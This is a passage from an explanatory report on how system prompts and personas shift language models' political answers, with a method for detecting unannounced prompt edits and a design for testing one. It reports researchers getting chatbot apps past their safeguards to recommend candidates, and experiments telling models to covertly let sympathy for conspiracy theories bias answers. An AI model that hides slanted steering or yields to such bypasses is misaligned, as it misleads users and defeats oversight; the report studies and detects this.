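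The personas moved the models a long way. The researchers scored economic and social views from 0 to 100 and measured how far each persona moved a model from its usual position on the two scales combined. Averaged over the 12 personas, the distance ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2. A description of a thoughtful person with no political views, about as long as the extreme personas, moved DeepSeek 3.9 points. Four of the extreme personas moved it 37.8 points on average, so prompt length explains little of the effect. Some of the 3.9 points may be chance, because DeepSeek's economic score under one persona had a standard deviation of 4.7 between runs.

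The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models' answers by 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. Most of the models started on the left, so they had further to move to reach the right. The left-wing persona brought the answers closer to its end of the economic scale, 7.9 points away on average compared with 11.5 for the right-wing one. A reader who sees only how far the answers moved could wrongly conclude that the models follow right-wing prompts more readily.

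More radical prompts didn't always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the intermediate one. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may have limited the effect, or that the models were already near the end of the range they had learned, but their data can't distinguish these explanations.

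Personas also affect answers on subjects they don't mention. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers wrote four personas with views on the economy and the power of government, but none on social questions. Each model's social score still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four. The persona that favoured both capitalism and state authority made every model socially traditional. An editor who gives Harbour a persona to influence its answers on taxes could therefore also change its answers on family life.

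The forced-choice format probably made the shifts look larger, although the models could choose "neutral". They chose it for 38% of the statements when given no persona, but for less than 2% when given the most radical left-wing persona.

Debevc and colleagues found similarly large shifts, with exceptions. On an economic scale from −10 to 10, Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Models told to be both left-wing and authoritarian followed only the left-wing part of the instruction. Excluding the smallest model, they moved left on 74% of the economic statements on average, but chose the authoritarian side on only 48% of the social ones, slightly less than random answers would. The personas also had much less effect on a practical task than on the questionnaire. When the models judged whether posts were hate speech, changing the political persona typically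 shifted the estimated probability by at most 14 percentage points.

### Why two studies divide the variance in opposite ways

Bućan and colleagues found that the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. The persona accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. The interaction between persona and model accounted for another 8% and 5%, meaning that the same persona moved some models further than others.

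Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave 26 models three political questionnaires, and differences between models accounted for 90% to 96% of the variance on the scales they tested.

Both results can be right, because a variance share depends on what the researchers varied. If a model's effect and a prompt's effect simply add up, and nothing else matters, the model's share is

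$$\frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{variance between prompts}}$$

Suppose one model scores half a point above the average of the two, and the other scores half a point below it. The variance between them is 0.5², or 0.25. The table shows how the model's share changes when an experimenter uses two prompts that move both models up or down by different amounts.

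| Effect of the prompts | Variance between models | Variance between prompts | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 points | 0.25 | 0.01 | 96% |
| ±0.5 points | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| ±2 points | 0.25 | 4 | 6% |

The models are one point apart in every row. Only the experimenter's choice of prompts has changed.

Sakhawat and colleagues are at the top of this table, or above it, because they didn't vary the prompt. They gave each questionnaire to each model ten times with the same instructions and analysed each scale separately. Their figure therefore compares the differences between models with the random variation between repeated runs. It shows that a model's score is repeatable under one prompt, but not whether the score would stay the same under a different one. The wording didn't vary within a scale, although Bućan and colleagues describe this earlier study as one that varied the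 wording.

Bućan and colleagues' study is at the bottom of the table because it used personas from across the political spectrum. They acknowledge that the prompts' share is therefore large "partly by construction", but argue that the models' small share is a real finding, since a model whose answers didn't change with the persona would have raised it. This argument is only partly convincing, because the shares add up to 100%, so more extreme personas reduce the models' share even if the differences between models stay the same. A single model whose answers didn't change would also mainly raise the share of the interaction between model and prompt, because it would differ from the others in opposite directions under left-wing and right-wing personas.

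The study's neutral persona gives a rough idea of how much the choice of prompts matters. It moved DeepSeek about a tenth as far as the extreme personas did. Because variance scales with the square of the distance, the variance between prompts would have been about one ninetieth as large if all 12 personas had been that mild. The model would then have mattered more than the prompt for economic scores and about as much for social ones. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because it extends one model's result to all seven.

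An editor considering one new line needs to know how many points it will move the answers, and neither percentage is much help with that. Evidence on one-line edits to real system prompts is very thin. Phan and colleagues used a real company's text but added all of it at once. The New York Times compared whole versions of Grok's prompt. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a one-line edit, but their entire system prompt was a voting instruction written for the test. Companies do remove lines one at a time, as xAI did after Grok's antisemitic posts and Anthropic did with its programming tool. But xAI published no figures, and Anthropic measured the quality of its tool's work, not its politics.

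Results from short test prompts may not apply to a real system prompt. In a prompt of several thousand words, other instructions, possibly including some to stay neutral, could weaken the effect of a new line. The effect could also be stronger if the new line contradicts an instruction that was restricting the model's answers.

### Does a model have a political position?

If answers change this easily, one could doubt that a model has any politics to measure. The argument runs:

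1. A model has a position on an issue only if it gives the same answer whenever someone asks the same question in different words.
2. Models often change their answers when only the wording changes.
3. So models have no political positions, and a test that assigns them one is measuring its own wording.

Bućan and colleagues come close to this view when they write that what such tests measure "may not be a fixed property of the model at all". Alali and colleagues cite earlier researchers who made the milder argument that inconsistent answers may show that a model doesn't understand the issue, while consistent ones may indicate a real leaning.

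How often models change their answers depends heavily on the model and the issue. Across the three direct wordings used by Alali and colleagues, Mistral-7B gave conflicting answers on 11 of the 24 issues, and GPT-5 on one, the Kashmir dispute. No model changed its answer that the Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified under any of the changes the researchers tried. On Kashmir, o3-mini first gave a neutral answer, but took a side after each of the four changes to the question. These results show at most that some models lack positions on some issues.

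It also sets a very strict standard for having a position. A person who supports rent caps in nine conversations out of ten has a view on rent caps, even if a clever question sometimes produces a different answer. By the same standard, a model has a position if its answers lean the same way across many wordings. The largest Gemma model leaned left-libertarian on about 70% of the statements, averaged over hundreds of combinations of language, wording and format. When Chen and colleagues reworded the instruction, the models they tested also agreed with Dutch and Norwegian parties about as much as before.

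A model's average may be stable because of a habit unrelated to politics. For example, a model that votes for almost every motion will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, under every paraphrase. Such a habit could explain the parliamentary results but not the Gemma result, because Debevc and colleagues scored the statements so that a model that always agreed, or always picked the same place in the list, would score exactly 50%.

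They also show why a position near the centre needs the same scrutiny. The smallest Gemma model scored close to zero on both scales, but its individual answers were not moderate. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for nearly 80% of the statements, whereas a moderate model would give mild answers. Its answers leaned left-libertarian on exactly half the statements, as random answers would, and no persona made it lean consistently in any direction, so the sceptic is probably right about this model.

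Another reply to the argument is that a model's default matters even if a prompt can change it. Most people who ask a chatbot about rent caps don't write its system prompt, so they get its default answers. These differ a great deal between models. In the test by Bućan and colleagues, when no persona was given, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" for 82% of the statements and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for only 6%. A publisher choosing between them for a news assistant would notice the difference, even though the model's average position accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

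But hardly anyone in the public uses a model without a system prompt. The companies' own products come with one, so the default answers people see depend on both the model and the prompt, and the company can change them overnight. That is a good reason to name the prompt when reporting a model's politics. The default still matters, because millions of people get those answers until the company changes them.

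Bućan and colleagues suggest that the limits on how far prompts can move a model's answers reveal more about the model than its starting point does. When they used four personas to ask for combinations of economic views and views on government, Qwen's average answers enclosed 39% of the possible range, and Gemini's only 13%. A system prompt can move the starting point but can't easily remove such a limit. Part of the limit may come from the questionnaire, however, if its statements tie the two kinds of view together.

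People's answers to political questions also change with the wording. Rugg's respondents differed by 21 points depending on whether the question said "forbid" or "allow", but many Americans of the time surely had views about free speech. Wording effects alone therefore don't show that a person or a model has no political opinions.

But pollsters do sometimes conclude that a respondent has no opinion. A third of the people in Bishop's experiment took a view on a law that didn't exist, and no one would say those people had a position on it. The comparison with people therefore supports judging each issue separately, and gives no reason to assume that a model's answer on an issue expresses a settled view.

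A model that plays a Marxist on request has shown only that it follows instructions, just as a debater can argue for a motion and then against it without changing her own opinion. The sceptic can also point out that no pollster could turn a respondent from a Marxist into a supporter of laissez-faire with one paragraph of instructions, but that doesn't show that the model has changed its mind. People can ask the debater afterwards what she really thinks, though, while Harbour's readers see only the answers it gives under the publisher's prompt, so for them the role is the only position Harbour has.

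## Testing the deployed assistant from outside

Most studies of how much prompts shift political answers used the developer interface (API), which lets researchers write the system prompt and send thousands of requests. Results from the API may not hold for the public app, where the company's own prompt, search, filters and memory of the user can change a political answer. The company can also change the app without notice.

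### What the product adds

A line in the Grok 4 prompt that xAI published in 2025, which Kröger and Barkett reprint, allows Grok to ignore a question's restrictions if it tries to force a certain format or a partisan response, and to look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. A questionnaire that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" imposes such a restriction. Without the line, the same model might choose an answer every time, and a researcher using the API would report a political profile that people using the app rarely see.

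Filters make refusals hard to interpret, because an outsider can't tell whether the model declined a question or a separate program blocked the answer.

Search matters most for questions about current events. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, point out that a model's training stops well before polling day, so it has to get anything recent about a race from web pages. Its answer can therefore change overnight when those pages change, even if the prompt and model stay the same.

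The best measurement of memory's effect comes from *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, which didn't know which answers were personalised, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The difference between the two answers without memory shows how much scores vary by chance. Turning memory on made answers differ by about 0.1 points more than that. On average, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party.

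This effect is small and the figures are preliminary, but it is still a problem for anyone testing a prompt edit, because the edit's effect may also be small. Asking ChatGPT hundreds of political questions from one account gives it a lot to store in memory, so tests of the app need memory switched off or new accounts.

Companies also update their models without announcing it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should follow the news from those whose answers should stay the same throughout the campaign. If answers to the second kind change, the model or the software around it has probably changed. They found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced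 updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild, but they persisted across questions.

### Convovo's test of the midterms

In a widely reported October 2026 study, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. It queried both models through their APIs, with web search on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the question ended with the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

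Those percentages leave out refusals. Convovo asked about each of the 479 races in its main sample three times, and 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, gives counts from the published data that allow a full breakdown:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Independent or other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

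GPT named a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named a Republican in 66% of all its answers. Both models refused more than a fifth of the time, even though the question included an instruction not to.

The lopsided results are also weak evidence of how strong each model's preference is. A model with a slight preference for one party can pick that party's candidate in almost every race if nothing else about the candidates outweighs it. The 479 results would then be more like repeated measurements of one preference than separate judgements. Other considerations sometimes outweighed this preference. In heavily Democratic districts, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 races, well below its overall rate, and Parikh found that Grok was more likely to favour the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a scandal. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

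### Search or training

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search off, giving the models the candidates' names. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined the other five. Grok declined 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. A later run on all 479 races gave a similar result. Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races, while GPT did so in 43.

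Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. The evidence for GPT is good, since the lean remained when there were no web pages to cause it. The evidence for Grok is weaker for several reasons:

- The question changed along with the search setting. As 林 notes, the original version gave only the name of the race, while the version in the full run also listed the candidates and their parties. A list of parties may make it more obvious that a question is partisan and so cause refusals. Testing this would require giving Grok the list with search on.
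- Refusing is not the same as having no preference. Grok's Republican picks disappeared, but 27 refusals don't show which candidate it would have chosen. The three Democratic picks are too few to help, because three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time.
- The model writes its own search terms. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and GPT more for healthcare and abortion. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat. If training made the models search differently, a lean that appears only with search on could still come from the weights. Giving both models the same web pages would help to separate the two.

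Grok's sources were partly conservative. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. But its results also included non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Miyazaki and Thompson traced the sources five models used for information about the Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times. The sources a model uses may depend on whether the user demands a choice or asks for information.

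Convovo's researchers wrote no system prompt, but they also found that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens, perhaps two pages of text, which they could neither read nor remove. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) mentions hidden instructions in only some requests, but both of the more detailed reports say the extra tokens were in all of them.

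Parikh said the tokens could be "hidden instructions". They could also be something routine, such as a description of the search tool, and nothing in the study shows that they concern politics. If they were also present when search was off, they weren't enough on their own to make Grok pick Republicans, though they could have affected how it searched. A model may still receive instructions when a researcher sends an API request without a system prompt.

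### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied that the study used a developer interface and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT users have a different experience. Convovo's own results support this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the question. The Princeton results also support it, since the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

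The objection is right about what Convovo's percentages describe. They show which party's candidates two models chose when a user demanded a name and the product's safeguards were absent, not what ChatGPT tells voters. They also don't measure sensitivity to a system prompt, because Convovo didn't compare different prompts.

The API results still matter because businesses build their own assistants through the API. A news site that bought GPT-6.1 Sol for Harbour would start from the model Convovo tested and would have to rely on its own system prompt for the safeguards that OpenAI provides in ChatGPT. Parikh also got the apps to make recommendations by using simple prompts designed to get round their safeguards, and the choices largely matched those from the API. This suggests that the apps hide the preference without removing it. Parikh argues that the preference could affect answers to less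 direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Convovo didn't test that, and a preference that decides a forced choice may have little influence on an answer that describes both candidates.

### How to detect an unannounced edit

An outsider who can't read the prompt can still find out whether the answers have changed. Kröger and Barkett adapted a method called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues had designed to detect whether someone was using a copied system prompt. It needs only the assistant's answers and works as follows:

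1. Write a few fixed questions on the subject. Kröger and Barkett used five in each experiment, such as whether schools should focus more on national pride or on past injustices.
2. Ask the assistant each question several times and keep the answers as a baseline.
3. Later, ask the same questions the same number of times again.
4. Turn every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model calculates so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
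5. Average the embeddings in each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.
6. For each question, mix the old and new answers together, deal them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
7. Count how often the shuffled groups are at least as dissimilar as the real batches. That share is the *p*-value. If it is below 0.05, report a change.

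The measure in step 5 is the cosine similarity. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two averages, it is

$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average embedding is (0.8, 0.6) before the system prompt changes and (0.6, 0.8) after. Both lists have a length of 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If only 12 of 1,000 random shuffles of the before and after answers give 0.96 or less, the *p*-value is 0.012, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

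The test shuffles answers only within each question, so answers about prayer in schools never get mixed with answers about pandemics. Its result applies only to the questions asked, so it does not count repeated answers as extra questions. But it would not detect a change in the assistant's answers on other subjects.

### Results on simulated edits

Kröger and Barkett simulated a company changing its prompt rather than monitoring a real product. They collected one batch of answers under an original prompt and another under an altered one. In some comparisons, they used the same prompt for both batches to see how often the test raised a false alarm.

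| Edit | Model | Edits detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a religious worldview | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Sympathise quietly with a political controversy or conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Make Grok 4's real prompt conservative and Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

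The second experiment is the most impressive. Its prompts told the model to let sympathy for a view, such as the theory that NASA faked the Moon landing, influence its answers without mentioning that sympathy. The questions were about general subjects such as economic inequality and school priorities. The test still missed only one edit in 186 comparisons.

Real prompts are much longer than the few-sentence prompts in the other experiments, and that length could have hidden the effect of the edit, but the test still detected it in Grok's prompt. All 37 detections came from repeated tests of the same edit, so they show that the test reliably catches that edit, not that it would catch 37 different ones. The edit was also large. Kröger and Barkett added one line about traditional values and Judeo-Christian ethics and changed four others, including one that now told Grok to check media viewpoints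 against "biblical values".

Finding no false alarms in 13 comparisons is weak evidence by itself that the false alarm rate is low. A test with a 5% rate would produce none about half the time, and even a 20% rate would be compatible with the result. Pooling the three experiments gives a better estimate of 2.6%, from 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons.

The lack of placebo edits is a more serious weakness. In every comparison, the prompt either stayed the same or gained ideological content. The results therefore show that the test can distinguish an edited prompt from an unedited one, but not that it can distinguish a political edit from a harmless one. Telling a model that it belongs to "a close-knit community" may change the tone of its answers whatever the community believes. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the method can flag differences that don't matter.

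### What an alarm means

The test can't show which way the answers moved, because a move to the left can lower cosine similarity as much as a move to the right. It also can't show whether the difference is large enough to matter, because even a trivial difference will produce a very low *p*-value if there are enough answers.

Scoring the stance of the answers would help with both. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing a model's answers with the positions of political parties, but think existing methods are too expensive to run often. Cost is less of an obstacle if the cheap test runs every day and the expensive scoring runs only when the cheap test raises an alarm. This would still miss edits that the cheap test doesn't detect. For example, if Harbour switches from always giving a balanced answer on rent caps to arguing for them half the time and against them the other half, the average embedding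 may hardly change.

The test also cannot show whether the company edited the prompt or replaced the model. Kröger and Barkett assume that the model stays the same. Over several months, that assumption is often false, as it was for the Grok releases that Timoneda compared. An outsider can narrow down the cause by also putting the same questions to the same model through the API on the same days. If only the app's answers change, the likely cause is the prompt, search, a filter or a different model behind the app. If both change at once, a new version of the model is more likely. This check is imperfect because the app may use a different version of the model from the one offered through the API.

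Monitoring a real product raises practical problems that did not arise in the simulation. A daily test with a threshold of 0.05 would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so an outsider needs a stricter threshold or a second batch of answers to confirm each alarm. Comparing each day only with the day before would miss the gradual drifts that Cen and colleagues observed, so it is safer to compare with an older baseline as well. The questions should also have answers that don't depend on the news.

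Collecting enough answers is feasible. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a website that questions consumer AI products every day about the 2026 elections, has gathered 274,931 answers. But its questions are about live races, so a change in the answers may reflect the campaign rather than an edit to the system prompt.

### What xAI and Anthropic publish

When a chatbot's answers change, outsiders can check its system prompt for a possible cause if the company publishes it. xAI has posted Grok's prompts on GitHub since May 2025, and Anthropic keeps dated versions of its prompts on its website. Readers can use both records to compare the wording before and after an announced edit, which isn't possible with most companies.

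xAI's text reveals more about search. The published Grok 4 prompt tells the model to look for sources that represent all sides of a controversial question. Anthropic omits its prompts for chats with search on, so its page doesn't show how Claude's instructions treat political sources, although questions about candidates are the ones most likely to need a search.

But xAI's record lacked the old instructions that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. It also lacks the modified prompt behind the "white genocide" replies. Kröger and Barkett wanted to use that prompt as a real test case but couldn't. Anthropic's page leaves out instructions tied to particular features. Neither company's published prompts show what text may accompany an API request, such as the extra tokens in Convovo's requests to Grok.

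An outsider also cannot directly confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. The change-detection test offers a partial check. If an app's answers shift while the published text stays the same, something unpublished has probably changed, though this could be the model rather than the prompt.

Even a complete system prompt may not explain a model's behaviour. Willison, for example, doubted that Grok 4's system prompt caused it to look up Musk's opinions.

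### The US rule on government purchases

The US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued in July 2025, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the order requires these models to be "truth-seeking" and to show "ideological neutrality", but defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Disclosing a system prompt is one way for a company to comply.

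Under the order, developers may build in partisan judgements only if the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order told the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, to let companies meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. It also told the office to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A company can therefore disclose its evaluations instead of its system prompt.

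The office's guidance, issued in December 2025, told agencies to request at least an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar technical summary, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. The system prompt is not on that minimum list.

The rule does little to help the public learn what instructions their chatbots have. It applies to what the government buys, and a company can comply by giving documents to an agency without publishing them. A prompt disclosed when the contract is signed may also be out of date within a week. Unless the contract requires the company to report later edits, the agency would have to detect them from the chatbot's answers, like any other outsider.

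## Designing a split-ballot test of a prompt edit

Someone outside a company can often tell that a chatbot's answers have changed, but not why. A researcher who writes the system prompt can change one line and keep everything else the same. Suppose an AI company publishes a system prompt of about 3,000 words, and an editor proposes adding the line "Be direct and do not hedge." The line looks harmless and doesn't mention politics. This study would test whether adding it changes the model's political answers. The edit and all the study's numbers are illustrative.

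### The arms

The researcher sends the same questions to the company's model through the developer interface, under five versions of the published prompt.

| Arm | Change to the published prompt | What the arm helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Nothing alone; it is the starting point |
| Original again | None | Chance differences between two runs |
| Edit | "Be direct and do not hedge", in eight phrasings | A quirk of one particular wording |
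| Placebo edit | Eight unrelated lines, such as "Use metres and do not abbreviate" | An effect of adding any line at all |
| Opposite edit | "Be cautious and qualify your answers", in eight phrasings | An effect that has nothing to do with directness |

The test uses eight phrasings of the edit, each paired with a placebo line that matches it in length and form. Every new line goes in the same place in the prompt. Running the original prompt twice gives the noise baseline, and the eight pairs allow a permutation test.

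Skipping the placebo would be risky because even an irrelevant line may change a model's behavior. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) added neutral filler to a Mandarin translation of the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 1.0 to 0.28 on a task that required handing complex analysis to a helper program. Gemini Flash 2.0's score rose from 0 to 1 on another task, which required a plain-text reply. These figures are rough because each task had only three trials.

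The eight phrasings should include descriptions, such as "Answers are direct and unhedged," as well as commands. Mason rewrote one of Claude Code's instructions as a list of what was disabled and what was required. Compliance with it then varied 81% less between four languages. This evidence is thin, since the *p*-value of 0.045 was the lowest that a comparison with 21 other tasks could produce. But if models do treat commands and descriptions differently, testing only commands would reveal little about the effect of the edit's meaning in general. Independent raters should also check that the phrasings are equivalent. "Take a clear position" would fail this check, because a direct answer can still be that the evidence is mixed.

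The opposite edit, a request for caution, tests whether directness explains a shift to the left. If it does, the request should move answers to the right or leave them unchanged. If both edits move answers to the left, something else is responsible. This test is weak when the original prompt already makes the model hedge on nearly everything, because asking for caution can then change little.

Helm and Priebe point out that when each version of the prompt gets its own separate answers, researchers can reuse those answers in any later comparison. If the editor proposes a different line next month, the researcher can add an arm for it and collect answers only for that arm, provided that the model hasn't changed. Rerunning part of the original arm alongside the new one would show whether it has.

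### When several lines change at once

Companies often change several lines of a prompt in one update. Anthropic said that a length limit it added to Claude Code's prompt hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing that line alone might have shown less harm or none.

Suppose the update that adds "be direct" also tells the model to match the tone of the user's message, keep answers short and prefer recent sources. A *factorial experiment* tests every combination of these lines. Four lines, each present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 arms. Each line is present in eight arms and absent from the other eight, so every answer helps to measure all four effects. With 60 items and five replicates, the experiment takes 4,800 answers.

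It can also reveal lines that matter only together. Here are invented average stances for two of the lines, on a scale from 1 (far left) to 5 (far right):

| | Without "match the tone" | With "match the tone" |
|---|---|---|
| **Without "be direct"** | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **With "be direct"** | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The *interaction* is the effect of "be direct" when the other line is present, minus its effect when the other line is absent:

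$$(3.6-3.0)-(3.1-3.0)=0.5$$

Testing one line at a time gives confusing results here. Adding each line separately to the old prompt produces shifts of 0.1 and 0, so a researcher may conclude that both lines are harmless. Removing each line separately from the new prompt produces drops of 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to almost twice the whole shift. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of software agents, rejects one-at-a-time tests for this reason. The public record of Grok's posts in July 2025 is also incomplete, because nobody outside xAI saw the old instructions running without the "politically incorrect" line.

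That study of software agents tested four parts using only half of the 16 possible combinations. For the four prompt lines, a suitable half is the eight arms with an even number of new lines (none, all four, or one of the six possible pairs). Each line appears in four of these arms, and its own effect isn't confused with the effect of any pair.

The researcher gives up the ability to separate the joint effects of some pairs of lines. Whenever one of these arms includes both or neither of "be direct" and "match the tone", it also includes both or neither of "keep answers short" and "prefer recent sources". If one of these pairs has a joint effect, the researcher can't tell from the data which pair it is. Each line's own effect is also mixed with any joint effect of the other three, which researchers usually assume is small.

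A handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a remedy that needs only four more arms. The researcher takes the four arms without "be direct" and runs them again with that line added. With all 12 arms, the researcher can separate every pair that includes "be direct" from the other pairs.

With only four lines, a full experiment needs 16 arms and half of one needs eight, so the saving is rarely worth the ambiguity. Longer lists have too many combinations to test them all. Mason split Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks, of which 34 had to stay because removing them would have broken its tools or security rules. Testing every combination of the other 22 would have required more than four million arms, so Mason removed each block separately, then ran a smaller set of arms in which every pair of blocks was missing together at least once. Debevc and colleagues chose their 300 combinations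 of prompt features with a Latin hypercube, a method that spreads the sample evenly across the values of each feature.

Mason's results show how much a line's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. Removing the block against time estimates lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average score on 22 tasks by 0.14. One task tested that block, but failing it completely would lower the average by only 0.045, so the model must also have followed other instructions less well. In the Spanish translation, removing the same block raised the average by 0.08. The tasks weren't political, and the model graded some of its own answers.

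### The questions

The main test uses 60 political items of three kinds:

- **Twenty survey questions.** Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took the neutral questions for POLI-SHIFT from the national election studies of Britain, the United States and Australia, which avoid openly partisan wording.
- **Twenty ordinary requests.** These resemble what people type into a chatbot, such as "What's the row about the asylum bill, and who's right?"
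- **Ten mirrored pairs.** Two users on opposite sides ask about the same issue. One writes, "My landlord has raised the rent again. Should the city cap rents?" The other writes, "The rent on my flat barely covers the mortgage. Should the city cap rents?" Averaging the two answers largely cancels the model's tendency to agree with the user, and the gap between them measures that tendency.

The model answers every question in its own words. A researcher who adds a rating scale has to fix its labels in advance and report them. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared 12 versions of a prompt and found that labelling the two ends of the scale with words moved the measured divide between political groups towards the human pattern in all six comparisons.

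A small pilot under the original prompt can show which items the model answers differently from run to run, and most of the test items should be of this kind. The test should also include a few settled questions, such as whether people are causing climate change, because telling the model "do not hedge" could make it less accurate. The pilot should also try a blunt instruction to argue for one side. If even that doesn't change the scores, the study can't detect a subtler shift, and finding no effect would mean little.

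Another 20 tasks have nothing to do with politics. Some should be tasks where the edit could plausibly do harm, which for this line means questions without a certain answer. For example, a user who describes a mild symptom and asks what illness it is should not get a confident diagnosis. The list should also include summaries, arithmetic and programming, because an edit can do harm where nobody expects it, as Anthropic's length limit did.

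Extremist replies are rare, so they need a separate sample of about 10,600 replies each for the edit and the placebo, at the rates assumed earlier. The sample should contain many different requests, some with a hostile thread above the question, since Grok's worst posts were replies to such threads. The researcher gives only the people coding the replies access to them, and publishes counts, categories and general descriptions. Publishing the replies in full would spread the propaganda, and publishing the requests that produced them would show others how to get more.

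### Running the test

Before collecting data, the researcher registers a plan with a public archive. The plan lists the arms, phrasings and items, the main measure, the analysis, and the smallest shift that would matter. It also separates intended effects from side effects. Here, the editor intends to reduce evasive answers, and a political shift to either side would be an unwanted side effect.

Registering a plan lets readers check whether the results match what the researchers predicted. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues predicted that framing would have larger effects when models answered in their own words, but for loaded terms, nine of the ten models showed the opposite. Researchers can still change a registered plan if they do so openly. Timoneda raised the number of conversations for each combination of model, topic and user from 3 to 50 in a dated amendment made before the main analysis.

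A program then shuffles the requests from all the arms and sends them during the same few hours, each in a fresh conversation. It records the time, the settings and the exact model version. If a company offers a dated version that it promises not to change, the researcher should use it.

Refusals count as results, but software that repeats a request until it gets a usable answer can hide them, and they may be more common on one side. In the part of POLI-SHIFT that described the user to the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts, even after retries, and it failed more often when the user was described as conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the model out of that comparison and analysed the missing answers separately.

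Two judge models from companies with no model in the test score each answer. They see the question and the answer but not which version of the prompt produced it. They still aren't fully blind, because a blunt answer is a strong clue that the prompt asked for bluntness. The researcher can test in advance whether bluntness affects the scores by writing 30 pairs of answers, with each pair stating the same position once bluntly and once cautiously, and having the judges score them. If the judges place the blunt answers further to one side, their instructions need revising before the study begins.

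People who don't know which arm each answer came from code a sample of about 400 answers, drawn equally from all five arms. A smaller sample can leave the error rate very uncertain. In Alali and colleagues' study, human coders agreed with 58 of the 60 labels they checked, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of 11%. People should also decide the labels for answers on which the two judges disagree. Timoneda excluded such answers and showed that the results held with either judge alone. In a test of "be direct", excluding them could bias the comparison, because the original prompt is likely to produce more ambiguous answers than the edited one.

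### The budget

Comparing the edit with the placebo takes 4,800 answers. The original prompt has only one wording, so the researcher asks each question 40 times per run to match the eight phrasings with five replicates each.

| Part of the study | Calculation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and placebo | 60 items × 8 phrasings × 2 arms × 5 replicates | 4,800 |
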